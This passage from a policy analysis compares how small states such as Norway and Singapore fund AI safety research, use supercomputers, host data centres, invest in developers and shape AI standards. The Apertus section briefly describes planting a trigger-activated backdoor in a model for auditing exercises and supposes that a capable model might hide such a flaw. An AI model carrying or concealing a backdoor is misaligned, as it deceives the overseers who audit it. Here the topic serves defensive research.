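Ruud also points out that AI Norway has to encourage people to use AI while warning them about its risks. The same unit could face pressure to approve a model it had reason to distrust.

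Other budgets with "safety", "trust" or "ethics" in their descriptions contain even less frontier work. The centre that serves as Singapore's AI safety institute has a S$50 million grant over five years, according to The Edge Singapore. That is S$10 million (about US$8 million) a year, not all of it for AI safety, and the money should run out in autumn 2027 unless Singapore renews it. Singapore's plan to put S$1 billion into public AI research from 2025 to 2030 follows more than S$500 million between 2019 and 2023, according to JTC's *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years to boost AI public research*, but both sums are for AI research in general.

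*Hard konkurranse om KI-milliarden* (Research Council of Norway, 2024) reports that 122 groups applied for a share of Norway's "AI billion", which was to fund four to six research centres. The proposals included a Norwegian Center for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security (Research Council of Norway, 2024), which was not among the six winners. However, one winner studies trustworthy AI and another, led by Simula, studies "sustainable, risk-averse and ethical AI". The government later put total funding for the six centres at NOK 1.3 billion (*Tale på NORA årskonferanse for 2026*, 2026). Simula opened its own Centre for AI Security and Safety in 2026. One half of the centre studies deliberate attacks and the other studies unintended harm (Simula, 2026).

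The Nordic countries' joint AI centre moved furthest from its original purpose. In 2023, a group of 23 experts on ethical AI recommended a Nordic Centre for Responsible AI. Nordic Innovation's *Laying the foundation for a Nordic-Baltic AI Center* shows that by the planning stage, the organisers were looking for partners that could drive "AI adoption". The Nordic Council of Ministers gave the centre DKK 30 million (a little under US$5 million). AI Sweden's *The Nordic Council of Ministers grants Nordic AI center 30 million DKK* (2025) says the money will speed up adoption and innovation. Mistakenly counting the grant as safety spending would more than double the Norwegian figure.

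Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Switzerland have no clear public figure for spending on frontier safety research. Their universities do relevant work, but the money comes from general AI programmes, so the total depends on which projects are counted. In February 2025, leading academic AI centres in Sweden, Finland, Denmark, Norway and Iceland agreed to work more closely together. WASP (2025), the Swedish partner, describes the subject of this collaboration as "foundational AI research" and mentions neither a budget nor a safety programme.

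#### Beside Britain and OpenAI

DSIT, then Britain's technology ministry, planned to spend £66 million on the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million (about US$80 million) in each of the next four years. The £60 million is ten times the annual budget of Singapore's centre and more than 25 times Norway's proposed safety funding.

The gap is smaller per person. Britain plans to spend about US$1.15 per inhabitant a year, Singapore about $1.30 and Norway about 50 cents, though Singapore's figure includes all of the centre's other work. By this measure, Singapore is not neglecting the subject. But testing, like cyber defence, has fixed costs, so building its own version of Britain's Zero Energy range would cost AI Norway as much as it would cost a larger country.

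Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, enough to run the British institute for almost 90 years. Developers have expanded a great deal since then. A small state can't keep up by paying for the same experiments, so it has to pick questions that developers neglect or shouldn't answer about themselves.

The Nordic countries could do more if they pooled their money. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that frontier safety will be Norway's main priority when it leads Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. If Sweden, Denmark and Finland each matched Norway's NOK 30 million, the four would have about $12 million a year, or 15% of the British budget. That might support one serious testing team instead of four small ones. The ministers have not announced a joint fund, and the history of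 the Nordic AI centre suggests that under a vague agreement the money could easily go to AI adoption instead of safety.

### Four supercomputers

Small states have spent much more on computers than on safety researchers. Sigma2's *Government Secures Norway's Short-Term Computing Needs* (2025) describes a proposal to give Norway's national supercomputing services NOK 380 million over two years, on top of NOK 50 million a year. That comes to NOK 240 million a year, eight times the proposed safety funding.

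| Machine | AI chips | Approximate power | Who gets time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI, Finland | 11,912 AMD MI250X | 7.1 MW | Researchers and companies, half through the EU's supercomputing body and half through a group of countries that includes all the Nordic ones and Switzerland |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 Nvidia GH200 | 7.1 MW | Mainly researchers, who compete with proposals |
| Gefion, Denmark | 1,528 Nvidia H100 | 2 MW | Companies and researchers, as customers of the company that runs it |
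| Olivia, Norway | 304 Nvidia GH200 | Under 1 MW | Mainly Norwegian researchers |

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, paid for most of Gefion, and a Danish state investment fund paid for the rest. LUMI is a good example of Nordic countries sharing a useful but expensive research machine, since Swedish and Danish researchers can apply for time on it through their own country's share.

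These were impressive machines when they opened. The Norwegian government's *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI* credits Olivia with 17 times the country's previous capacity. They are very small beside the largest commercial data centres, however. Epoch AI estimated that in September 2026 the largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2 in the United States, had 946 megawatts of IT power, meaning power for the computers themselves. Alps draws about 7.1 megawatts when it runs the standard test for ranking supercomputers:

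946 ÷ 7.1 ≈ 133.

At full power, Colossus 2 would use as much electricity in five and a half hours as Alps uses in a month. The gap in computing is probably wider, because newer chips do more work with the same power. Together, the four machines in the table would draw less than 2% of Colossus 2's power.

This hardly matters for most of the research described above. If Norway reserved 5% of Olivia for safety research, researchers would have 15 chips, enough to run three open models of 70 billion parameters at once. A permanent reservation would let a team test a new open model in the week it came out. Otherwise the team would have to apply for time and compete with climate scientists and drug researchers, who have used such machines for much longer and know how to write a successful proposal.

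There is little public evidence that loss-of-control research has had much time on any of the four machines. Their operators tend to advertise work on climate, medicine, industry and language models. Sigma2's budget includes NOK 20.7 million a year for work with the National Library on Norwegian and Sami language models, but no similar sum for testing those models. A safety project could qualify for time on most of these machines, so the shortage of safety work may have more to do with how few safety teams exist to apply than with eligibility rules.

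Norway might also get help from Britain, since the two countries' joint statement of November 2026 covers cooperation on computing as well as testing. But the ministers mainly had commercial hosting and new AI hardware in mind, and the Cabinet Office makes all cooperation subject to each side's "available resources".

### Apertus

In September 2025, the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model built on the Alps supercomputer in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Most developers of open models publish only the weights. The Swiss team also published material that safety researchers rarely get: its training code, the means to reconstruct the training data, and copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

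The size of the project shows what a public machine can do. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. The larger Apertus learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

If each chip performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, training takes almost six million chip-hours. Using the whole machine, Alps could finish in a little over three weeks, while Gefion would need more than five months and Olivia over two years. The training compute is also about six times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, which would therefore forbid Switzerland from training such a model from scratch again.

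Apertus appeals to safety researchers mainly because they can trace a behaviour to its cause, which they could only guess at with an ordinary open model. If Apertus flatters users or gives dangerous advice, a researcher can search the training data for the source, check copies saved during training to see when the behaviour appeared, and train a small model without the suspect data. Retraining even the smaller Apertus in full would occupy all of Olivia for about three months, so most teams would use a fraction of the data.

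Researchers can also test methods for inspecting models by planting a flaw for them to find. One team could train a hidden flaw into a copy of Apertus, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and challenge another team to find it. The first team knows what the flaw is, so it can check the second team's answer.

When Apertus came out, it was well behind the frontier and performed roughly as well as open models from the year before. A method that finds a planted flaw in it might miss a more capable model's efforts to hide one. Stronger open models from China are better for studying recent abilities, but their developers reveal much less about how they made them. A small state can benefit from Apertus without training a similar model, since researchers in Finland and Singapore can already use it. Spending more on experiments with Apertus would probably do more for safety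 than building another national language model.

### Whether the experts stay

All this depends on experts, and frontier developers may hire away the ones a small state trains. If an expert costs NOK 1.5 million a year, including overheads, AI Norway's NOK 30 million pays for 20 people and nothing else. To keep 20, it has to hire five a year if they stay for four years on average, but about 13 a year if they leave after 18 months, and most of its staff will then still be learning the job.

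Available evidence suggests that companies attract most people trained in AI. Stanford HAI's 2024 *AI Index* found that 71% of new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities went into industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011. Only 20% stayed in academia. But the industry figure includes every kind of company, from hospital software firms to OpenAI, and it covers only two countries, both close to most of the developers.

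Researchers don't always have to emigrate to join a developer. Google has had a large research office in Zurich for years, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since opened offices there. OpenAI started its Zurich office with three researchers from Google DeepMind, and Meta hired all three within a year. Switzerland may collect such researchers' taxes and keep some of their knowledge, but a public institute would have to outbid three or four of the world's richest companies to employ them.

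There are no good figures on where safety researchers trained in Oslo, Zurich or Singapore go afterwards. Singapore's centre could meet its target of training 100 people even if all of them left. A more useful target would be based on how many still work on safety five years later, and how many of those work for someone other than a developer.

People can also move from AI companies to public institutes, as some of the British institute's staff did. But that institute could offer recruits early access to unreleased models and a budget that no small state has matched. Norway could offer interesting work on verification or open models, but an expert on testing frontier models may not want a job without access to those models.

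If a Danish researcher leaves for Anthropic and improves how it tests its models, people everywhere may benefit, including Danes. Such departures harm oversight more than research, because a published method remains useful after its inventor leaves, but a government that loses its only expert can no longer judge whether a developer's safety report leaves out something important. Simula's researchers did this kind of review in 2026. They compared recent reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and concluded that nobody should treat the reports as independent assurance.

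Staff who hope to work for a developer may also be reluctant to criticise it. A government could require them to wait before joining a company they have tested, but this would make the jobs harder to fill unless the government paid them during the wait. A state with a small budget may do better to pay a few senior people enough to stay and have them turn their work into open tools that new colleagues can learn quickly.

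## Do data centres and shareholdings give a state a say?

Norway will soon have far more AI computing power on its territory than its researchers could use, but private companies will own nearly all of it. The Norwegian state also owns more than 1% of some of the largest American technology companies through its investment fund. Frontier developers need both computers and investors, so a government that supplies either might hope to get safer models in return. There is little sign yet that any government has managed this.

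### Stargate Norway without OpenAI

In July 2025 OpenAI, the London data centre company Nscale and the Norwegian investment company Aker announced "Stargate Norway", a data centre near Narvik in the Arctic. Nscale (2025) planned 230 megawatts (MW) of capacity, hoped to add another 290 MW, and aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale and Aker would each own half, and OpenAI would be an early customer.

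OpenAI never concluded an agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft had already signed a binding five-year contract, which Aker (2025) valued at about $6.2 billion. In April 2026, Microsoft agreed to rent more than 30,000 additional chips, which Nscale (2026) plans to deliver in 2027. Nscale has taken over the whole project, but Aker remains one of Nscale's main shareholders and has a seat on its board.

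Satellite images in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* suggest that nothing was running at the Narvik site in July 2026. Epoch AI expected 92 MW of computers there by the end of the year, with the computing power of about 265,000 H100 chips. That would be roughly twice RAND's estimate for all of Europe at the start of 2026, though the two estimates may not count chips in the same way. The builders' timetable is slower. Fenstad (2026) reports in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* that they will finish three buildings with a total of 100 MW in 2027.

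### What the host can control

In Norway, municipalities decide whether a company may build a data centre, and grid companies decide whether there is enough power for it, as Schjødt's *New resolutions on data centres from the Norwegian Parliament* explains. Once the data centre opens, its operator must follow the digitalisation ministry's data centre regulation, *Forskrift om datasenter* (2024), which applies to operators above 0.5 MW. The regulator can fine them up to 5% of their annual turnover. The law firm CMS's *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation* (2026) summarises the powers the government added in July 2026.

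| Subject | What Norwegian authorities can do | Where their power ends |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Refuse a grid connection, or move another customer up the queue for national security | They cannot use the new queue power to take capacity that a customer already uses |
| Security | Order an independent audit at the operator's expense | The rules do not cover customers' own servers or software |
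| Customers | Obtain a customer's name, contact details and equipment location, under certain conditions | The customer may be a cloud company with customers of its own |
| Incidents | Require a report of any serious breach of the data centre's security or service | A model can be dangerous without disrupting the data centre |
| Crises | Order the operator to run its services with staff and technology in Norway | This gives the state no right to a customer's model |

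The third column matters most for frontier safety. Datacenter Forum explains that the security rules concern the placement of equipment, power, cooling and internal networks. Suppose a developer rented computers in Narvik from Microsoft and trained a model there that was good at planning cyberattacks. The Norwegian regulator could find out that Microsoft was a customer and check that the building was secure, but it would have no right under these rules to ask what the model could do.

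The Norwegian government wrote the customer rules to address a different danger. Its *An industry that contributes to a more secure and prepared Norway* warns that foreign states have rented servers in Norway while posing as ordinary businesses, and can use them to attack targets in Norway and elsewhere. Knowing a customer's name helps in tracing such an attack, but it is little help in judging whether a well-known company's model is safe.

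Switching off the power would not give Norway control of a model either, though it could cause an expensive interruption. A developer that used Narvik to serve its customers would keep copies of the weights elsewhere. If it was training a model there, it would save copies along the way and could resume in another data centre.

### How easily a tenant can leave

A host state has the most legal power before it connects a data centre to the grid, but that is also when a customer can most easily go elsewhere, as OpenAI did. In October 2026 Microsoft pulled out of Nscale's first British site because the electricity would arrive late. It then dropped an option to more than double its contract in Texas (Seglsten, 2026, *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*).

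Leaving becomes harder once a customer has signed a contract and the computers are running. But at Narvik the chips probably belong to Nscale, the landlord, so Nscale bears most of the sunk cost. The Norwegian state shares some of that risk through its export finance agency, Eksfin, one of five lenders that committed $790 million to the site in May, according to Nscale (2026). If Norway drove Microsoft away, it could hurt a project it helped finance.

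A rough calculation shows how much the location is worth to a tenant. Epoch AI puts electricity in Narvik at 4 to 5 cents a unit, against up to 10 cents elsewhere in Europe. If a unit is a kilowatt-hour and the site uses all 230 MW throughout the year, a saving of 5 cents comes to

230,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.05 ≈ $100 million a year.

Microsoft's first contract alone averages about $1.2 billion a year, so cheap electricity is a modest part of the cost. A safety rule that cost much more than $100 million a year could make another site more attractive. Norway might be able to ask for more if other countries had no electricity to offer, since Microsoft left the British site over a delay, not the price.

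A host state can also apply pressure through delays, but these mostly hurt the company that leases out the data centre. EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* reports that Nscale's other Norwegian site, at Glomfjord, was six months late in October, partly because of local regulations. It identifies the customer as ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Nscale's contracts include penalties for late delivery, so a delay would give it a strong reason to lobby the Norwegian government, but would give ByteDance much less reason to change how it trains its models.

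Leicht hopes that a developer would lobby Washington on behalf of a country that hosted its computers. Whether it would do so depends on how badly it needs them. The data centre in Narvik is expected to have 92 MW of power, about a tenth as much as Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre. Microsoft would want to keep the Narvik capacity but could manage without it.

### Conditions that a host could set

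Norway is deciding whether large data centres should need a national licence. In March 2026 parliament rejected a licensing scheme that would have required openness about owners and customers. In July the digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, still opposed licensing and warned that it might break the rules of the European Economic Area, which gives Norway access to the EU's single market (Digi.no, 2026, *Flere partier krever konsesjonskrav for datasentre*). By 9 November the government had changed course and announced its plan (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2026, *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge*). On 3 December five parties agreed on a wider deal that includes a study of a permit scheme (Teige, 2026, *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans*).

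The debate about data centres is mainly about electricity. Norwegian data centres use about 2 terawatt-hours a year, and Narvik alone would use the same amount again at full load. The government wants to favour "socially useful" data centres, and Tveitdal (2026) reports in *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre* that the government may follow Denmark, which has defined the term in law. There is no well-known case of a host state making a data centre's permit depend on how its tenants test or control their AI models. The British-Norwegian statement of November 2026 doesn't set such a condition either, since the Cabinet Office lists commercial hosting and AI testing as separate areas of cooperation.

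A Norwegian definition of social usefulness could include safety research. If the state reserved 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects at Narvik, researchers would have the equivalent of 2,650 H100 chips, compared with 304 broadly comparable chips in Olivia, Norway's public supercomputer. The idea is plausible because Nscale's original announcement promised Norwegian researchers and start-ups priority access. A licence could also require tenants to declare very large training runs, or to let engineers practise verification methods on part of the site.

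Reserving computers is probably the easier request, because the tenant loses a little capacity but keeps its secrets. It would help Norwegian research without giving Norway influence over Microsoft. A duty to declare training runs would come closer to oversight, but a small country would struggle to impose it alone. The other Nordic countries could make the duty harder to avoid by adopting the same rule, since they also offer cheap power and a cold climate.

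#### The United Arab Emirates

Hosting on a much larger scale has not reversed this relationship. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, more than 20 times the size of the Narvik site. The Emirati company G42 would build 1 gigawatt of it, called "Stargate UAE", for OpenAI and its partners to use.

Washington set the important conditions. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, to stop chips from reaching unauthorised users, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the export to G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements.

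These rules protect American chips and technology, and are not Emirati rules about how OpenAI should test its models. The UAE may get computing power that most countries cannot buy, but it had to accept more supervision from the supplier of the chips. Hosting also did not exempt the UAE from the American export order of June 2026.

### Norway as a shareholder

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the country's oil and gas revenue and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. In June 2025 it held 1.35% of Microsoft, a stake worth about $50 billion, and its largest shareholding was in Nvidia. The fund buys almost exclusively listed shares, so most of its interest in OpenAI and Anthropic has come through its shares in large companies that invested in them, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet.

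Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of Norway's central bank that runs the fund, published its expectations on responsible AI in 2023. It wants company boards to take responsibility for AI, companies to be open about how they use it and able to explain how it works, and managers to deal with risks before they cause harm. It also supports government regulation of AI. These requests are sensible but general enough to apply to a bank that buys a chatbot as well as to a frontier developer, and they do not set a point at which a developer should stop training a model.

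The fund sometimes votes against management. In February 2024 it supported a proposal for Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The proposal failed with 37.5% of the vote, a strong result for its kind. In December 2025 the fund backed a proposal for Microsoft to report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems. It also opposed Satya Nadella's reappointment as chairman and his pay. It lost all three votes. Even when a shareholder proposal at an American company passes, it is usually only advice to the board, and both of these were for reports rather than changes to a model.

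#### What a stake is worth in votes

Microsoft gives each ordinary share one vote, so 1.35% of the shares brings 1.35% of the votes. At Meta, founder Mark Zuckerberg holds nearly all of a special class of shares with ten votes each. In rounded figures, Meta has 2.2 billion ordinary shares and 340 million special ones:

- total shares: 2.2 billion + 0.34 billion = 2.54 billion
- total votes: 2.2 billion + (10 × 0.34 billion) = 5.6 billion.

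A fund that owned 1.2% of Meta would have about 30 million ordinary shares, which would carry 30 million of the company's 5.6 billion votes, or a little over 0.5%. Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes, so he can defeat a proposal even if every other shareholder supports it, and the other shareholders cannot remove him. A proposal that gets 20% of all votes may have the support of about half of the other shareholders, so a low result can hide a lot of discontent.

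Alphabet's founders have a similar arrangement, with a little over half of the votes. The terms an investor negotiates can matter more than the size of its stake. 杨 (2026) reports in *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* that Nvidia owns more than 5% of Nscale, but in non-voting shares. Aker, by contrast, has a seat on Nscale's board.

### Singapore's investment in Anthropic

Singapore has invested more directly in a frontier developer. In February 2026 GIC, which manages much of the country's reserves, and the American investor Coatue led a $30 billion funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Temasek, an investment company owned by Singapore's finance minister, also took part. Neither GIC nor Temasek published the size of its stake, but at that valuation an investment of $2 billion would have bought about 0.5% of the company.

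GIC was in a better position to bargain than an investor who buys shares on a stock exchange. Someone who buys Microsoft shares usually pays another shareholder, so Microsoft receives nothing. In a funding round the money goes to the company, and the investor can ask for something in return before paying. In principle, GIC could have asked Anthropic to give Singapore's AI safety institute early access to its models.

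There is no public sign that Singapore's shareholding in Anthropic gave its government a say, and in October Singapore still had no priority access to the company's unreleased models. If shareholdings reliably gave governments a say, Singapore should have been among the first to benefit.

One explanation is that Singapore did not try. GIC and Temasek both say that the government does not direct their individual investments. This separation reassures companies that might otherwise suspect Singapore of buying shares for political reasons, so ministers could not use the investments as leverage without damaging an arrangement that has served the country well.

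Anthropic's structure limits its investors' influence too. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of its directors. The trust is meant to stop investors from pushing the company to put profit before safety, but it would also make it harder for an investor to push it to put safety first. Anthropic also had plenty of other investors to choose from, so a demanding one could have lost its place in the funding round.

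### Profiting from the companies a state oversees

A government that owns part of an AI company benefits when the company grows, and strict oversight may slow that growth. If controls on frontier models cut Microsoft's share price by 10%, Norway's stake, at its mid-2025 value, would lose about $5 billion. That is more than 1,600 times what the government has proposed to spend on frontier safety and model evaluation in 2027.

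Norway has already had to weigh its principles against its holdings in large technology companies. Its sovereign wealth fund has long had ethical rules under which an independent council can recommend selling a company's shares. In November 2025 parliament suspended these exclusions while the government reviewed the rules, partly to avoid selling shares in some of the main companies behind frontier AI. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg had warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. The immediate dispute was about business connected with Israel, not AI safety. The review was also reasonable on financial grounds, since a fund that sold its shares in the largest companies would no longer track the world market.

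This is awkward for Norway, which helped to launch the Call for Control. Critics could suspect it of going easy on American developers, and American officials could suspect it of using its money to interfere with them. Singapore has a similar problem. If its testers found a serious flaw in an Anthropic model, publishing it might reduce the value of GIC's investment. There is no evidence that this conflict of interest has affected a test, but Singapore wants China to trust its judgement and should expect Beijing to raise the question.

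The conflict is less severe for a fund that owns a little of almost everything than for an investor with a large bet on one AI developer. If an AI-enabled attack shut down banks, ports and hospitals around the world, Norway's fund would lose money on its shares in thousands of other companies. It should therefore want AI developers to take more care than their founders might choose to. But the risk of a rare catastrophe is easy to overlook when a rise in Nvidia's share price immediately increases the year's returns.

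A government can reduce this conflict of interest by keeping its testers separate from its investors. The testing institute could publish its results without consulting the finance ministry, and the state could disclose its holdings in any company the institute tests. Norway already publishes its shareholdings and how it votes them. Singapore is less open, although Anthropic has announced investments from the state-owned investors GIC and Temasek.

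### What owners can get from a hearing

Defenders of state shareholding can reply that votes are only part of an owner's influence. Norges Bank Investment Management holds thousands of company meetings a year, and managers have reason to listen to one of their largest shareholders. The fund's representatives can ask a board who is responsible for AI risk, why the company refused to let an outside evaluator publish, or whether staff can report a dangerous model without losing their jobs. Directors who have to answer these questions may prepare more carefully.

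The fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, has interviewed Sam Altman and Dario Amodei on the fund's podcast. Anthropic wasn't a listed company when Amodei appeared, so he was not there to please a shareholder. The fund's size and reputation seem to give it access that its votes do not. That access may help Norwegian officials who would otherwise struggle to meet the head of a frontier developer.

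A shareholder that gets a hearing has leverage only if the company risks something by ignoring its request. Norway's fund could sell its Microsoft shares, but other investors would buy them and Microsoft would keep operating. Voting against a director would target an individual and could affect the result of a close vote. The fund would have a better chance if it worked with other large shareholders on one specific demand, such as access for independent evaluators before a release. Norway, which owns shares in Microsoft and Alphabet, and Singapore, which owns shares in Anthropic, could also agree to make that demand at the same time.

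## Do standards written by small states get used?

Small states help write the technical standards that customers and regulators often use to decide what to demand from AI developers. Customers can back their demands by refusing to buy, and regulators by imposing fines, while shareholders can only ask a developer to be more careful. So far, small states' work on standards has dealt mostly with how companies use AI, and much less with the dangers of frontier models.

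### How a voluntary document gains force

Nobody has to follow a technical standard just because experts drafted it and a standards body adopted it. It starts to matter when someone with power over a company refers to it, for example a hospital in a tender, an insurer in a policy, a regulator in a rule or a judge in a ruling.

The EU has the most formal procedure, which the European Commission described in a reply to the European Ombudsman:

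1. The Commission asks one or more European standards bodies for a standard to support a law. For AI these are CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC.
2. A committee drafts the standard, and the national members vote on it.
3. The Commission checks the text against the law.
4. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the corresponding part of the law.

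The first AI standard has now gone through all four steps. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and its citation in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October. The standard sets out how providers of "high-risk" AI, such as hiring software, should organise their governance, documentation and quality control (CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026)).

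Courts can also give a standard legal force. After cracks appeared in a Dublin youth centre, the builder, James Elliott Construction, blamed the stone it had bought and disagreed with the supplier about whether the stone met a European standard. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a standard is part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it.

Insurers have done less with AI standards so far. Teo said in February 2026 that people at Davos had discussed insurance schemes as an incentive for model developers, but had not found an easy answer.

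### One country, one vote

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42. Each participating country has one vote, so Singapore's vote counts as much as China's. But more than 30 countries take part, so a single vote rarely decides the outcome.

A country has more influence over a standard if it helps draft it than if it only votes on it. A new project needs the support of two-thirds of the countries that vote, and at least five must promise to supply experts. Those experts then write the text in a small group, mostly by consensus. A country that sent no experts can still comment or vote no at the end, but by then it can't easily redesign the document.

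Singapore has used this route. In April 2026 it hosted SC 42's plenary meeting, the first in South-East Asia, and promoted its own proposal for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says the proposal builds on Singapore's domestic testing tools. It covers red-teaming and benchmarking (scoring a system on a fixed set of tasks). The announcement calls it the first international standard of its kind, but ISO lists it only as an approved work item, meaning a new project still under development. It is planned as a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is not yet ready for a full standard.

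The proposal's text, in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, is also modest. It covers systems that take text prompts and answer in text, and leaves out attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data. It also sets no minimum number of prompts, although one of its aims is to make results comparable. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 200, a tester who tries 50 prompts has a 78% chance of seeing none, while one who tries 1,000 has a chance of less than 1%. Both could follow the specification and reach opposite conclusions. If the final text requires testers to report how many prompts they used, readers could at least see that the tests differed in size.

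Singapore does not control what happens to its proposal. MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, is helping to write it. The consortium brings useful expertise, and companies may be more willing to use a method they helped design, but they may also prefer one that their products pass.

Singapore is also helping its neighbours take part. During the plenary it ran a workshop with the American standards body, ANSI, to train South-East Asian countries in AI standards. If more of them join SC 42 and agree with Singapore, its proposals will start with several votes instead of one.

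A Nordic country could do something similar without hosting a conference. Simula's Norwegian tests, in which one AI model plays a persistent user, would fit the scope of 42119-8 well. Norway could send a Simula researcher to the drafting group to write a section on testing under sustained pressure.

### Small members in the European committees

Norway has no vote on EU laws, but its standards body can vote on the standards that support them. CEN-CENELEC's *The new EU Reg. 2022/2480 and its impact* (2023) explains that since July 2023, members from the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) have had the final say on any standard the EU requests. Switzerland and Britain can vote too, but the EEA members can overrule them.

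Members' votes in the European standards bodies carry different weights. CEN requires the support of 55% of the members that vote, representing 65% of the population of the voting countries. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members and 71% of the weighted votes. CEN-CENELEC (2026) lists the weights.

| Country | Share of population in CEN | Weight in CENELEC | Final say on standards the EU requests |
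|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 13.29% | 29 | Yes |
| Sweden | 1.68% | 10 | Yes |
| Denmark | 0.95% | 7 | Yes |
| Finland | 0.90% | 7 | Yes |
| Norway | 0.89% | 7 | Yes |
| Switzerland | 1.44% | 10 | No |
| United Kingdom | 11.02% | 29 | No |

CENELEC's weights favor small countries more. Norway has almost a quarter of Germany's weight there, with one-fifteenth of its population. In CEN, the five Nordic countries have only about 6% of the EEA members' population. With nine allies, they could still block a standard without any large country's help, because 14 of the 29 EEA members are enough to keep support below 55%. They would then still need enough support to pass a better standard.

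Small members also do much of the work of developing standards. Denmark's standards body runs the secretariat of JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. The secretariat must stay neutral on content, but it organises the work and sees every problem early. Norway hosted more than 300 experts from 24 countries at the committee's May 2025 meeting in Stavanger (CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*). Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000 people, has 28 delegates on its national AI standards committee, and Germany would need almost 3,500 to match that per person.

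CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the two bodies asked for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A country with no experts active there could not expect a place in that group, whatever its voting weight. The delay also affected the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gives late standards as one reason complying had become more burdensome than expected.

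Singapore has no vote in the European committees, but its work could still reach Europe because JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, can adopt documents from SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee for AI. Adoption isn't automatic, though. ISO and IEC published a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023, but JTC 21 still wrote its own standard, EN 18286, to fit the EU's law.

### What Singapore has produced

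AI Verify, launched in 2022, is the oldest of Singapore's main tools. Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of a new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes it as a way for companies to check their AI systems against internationally recognised principles, such as fairness and robustness. A company runs technical tests on its system, answers questions about how it manages it, and gets a report. The process is voluntary, and there is no overall pass mark. IMDA has since updated the framework for generative AI.

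IMDA has also made AI Verify easier to combine with foreign rules. In 2023 it worked with NIST, the American standards agency, to publish a "crosswalk", a table that matches AI Verify's checks to the parts of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A later crosswalk covers ISO/IEC 42001. A bank that has completed AI Verify can use these tables to see what it still has to do for an American customer or an ISO auditor, but the tables don't mean that NIST or ISO accepts AI Verify reports.

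Three large developers, Google, Microsoft and Meta, were among the first companies to test AI Verify or comment on it. But a company can do either without changing a product, and the tool mainly suits businesses that deploy AI, such as banks and airlines.

Singapore's second main document is its governance framework for AI agents, which IMDA published in January 2026 and updated in May. It recommends that organisations limit what an agent can do, keep people accountable for it and use technical controls. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* adds that they should introduce agents gradually, monitor them, and tell users what an agent can do and which data it can see. The May update also covers groups of agents, agents supplied by other companies, and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore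 IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

An office that followed this advice might have prevented some of the leaks that Singapore and South Korea found in their joint tests, for example by withholding confidential information that an agent did not need for its task. But the framework is guidance, so organisations are not required to follow it.

More than 60 companies gave feedback for the update to Singapore's agentic AI governance framework, and its case studies involve Google, Tencent, Workday and PwC (MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026)). Few governments could get an American and a Chinese technology company into the same document. But a company may offer a case study because it already follows the recommended practices, so its case study doesn't show that the framework changed anything.

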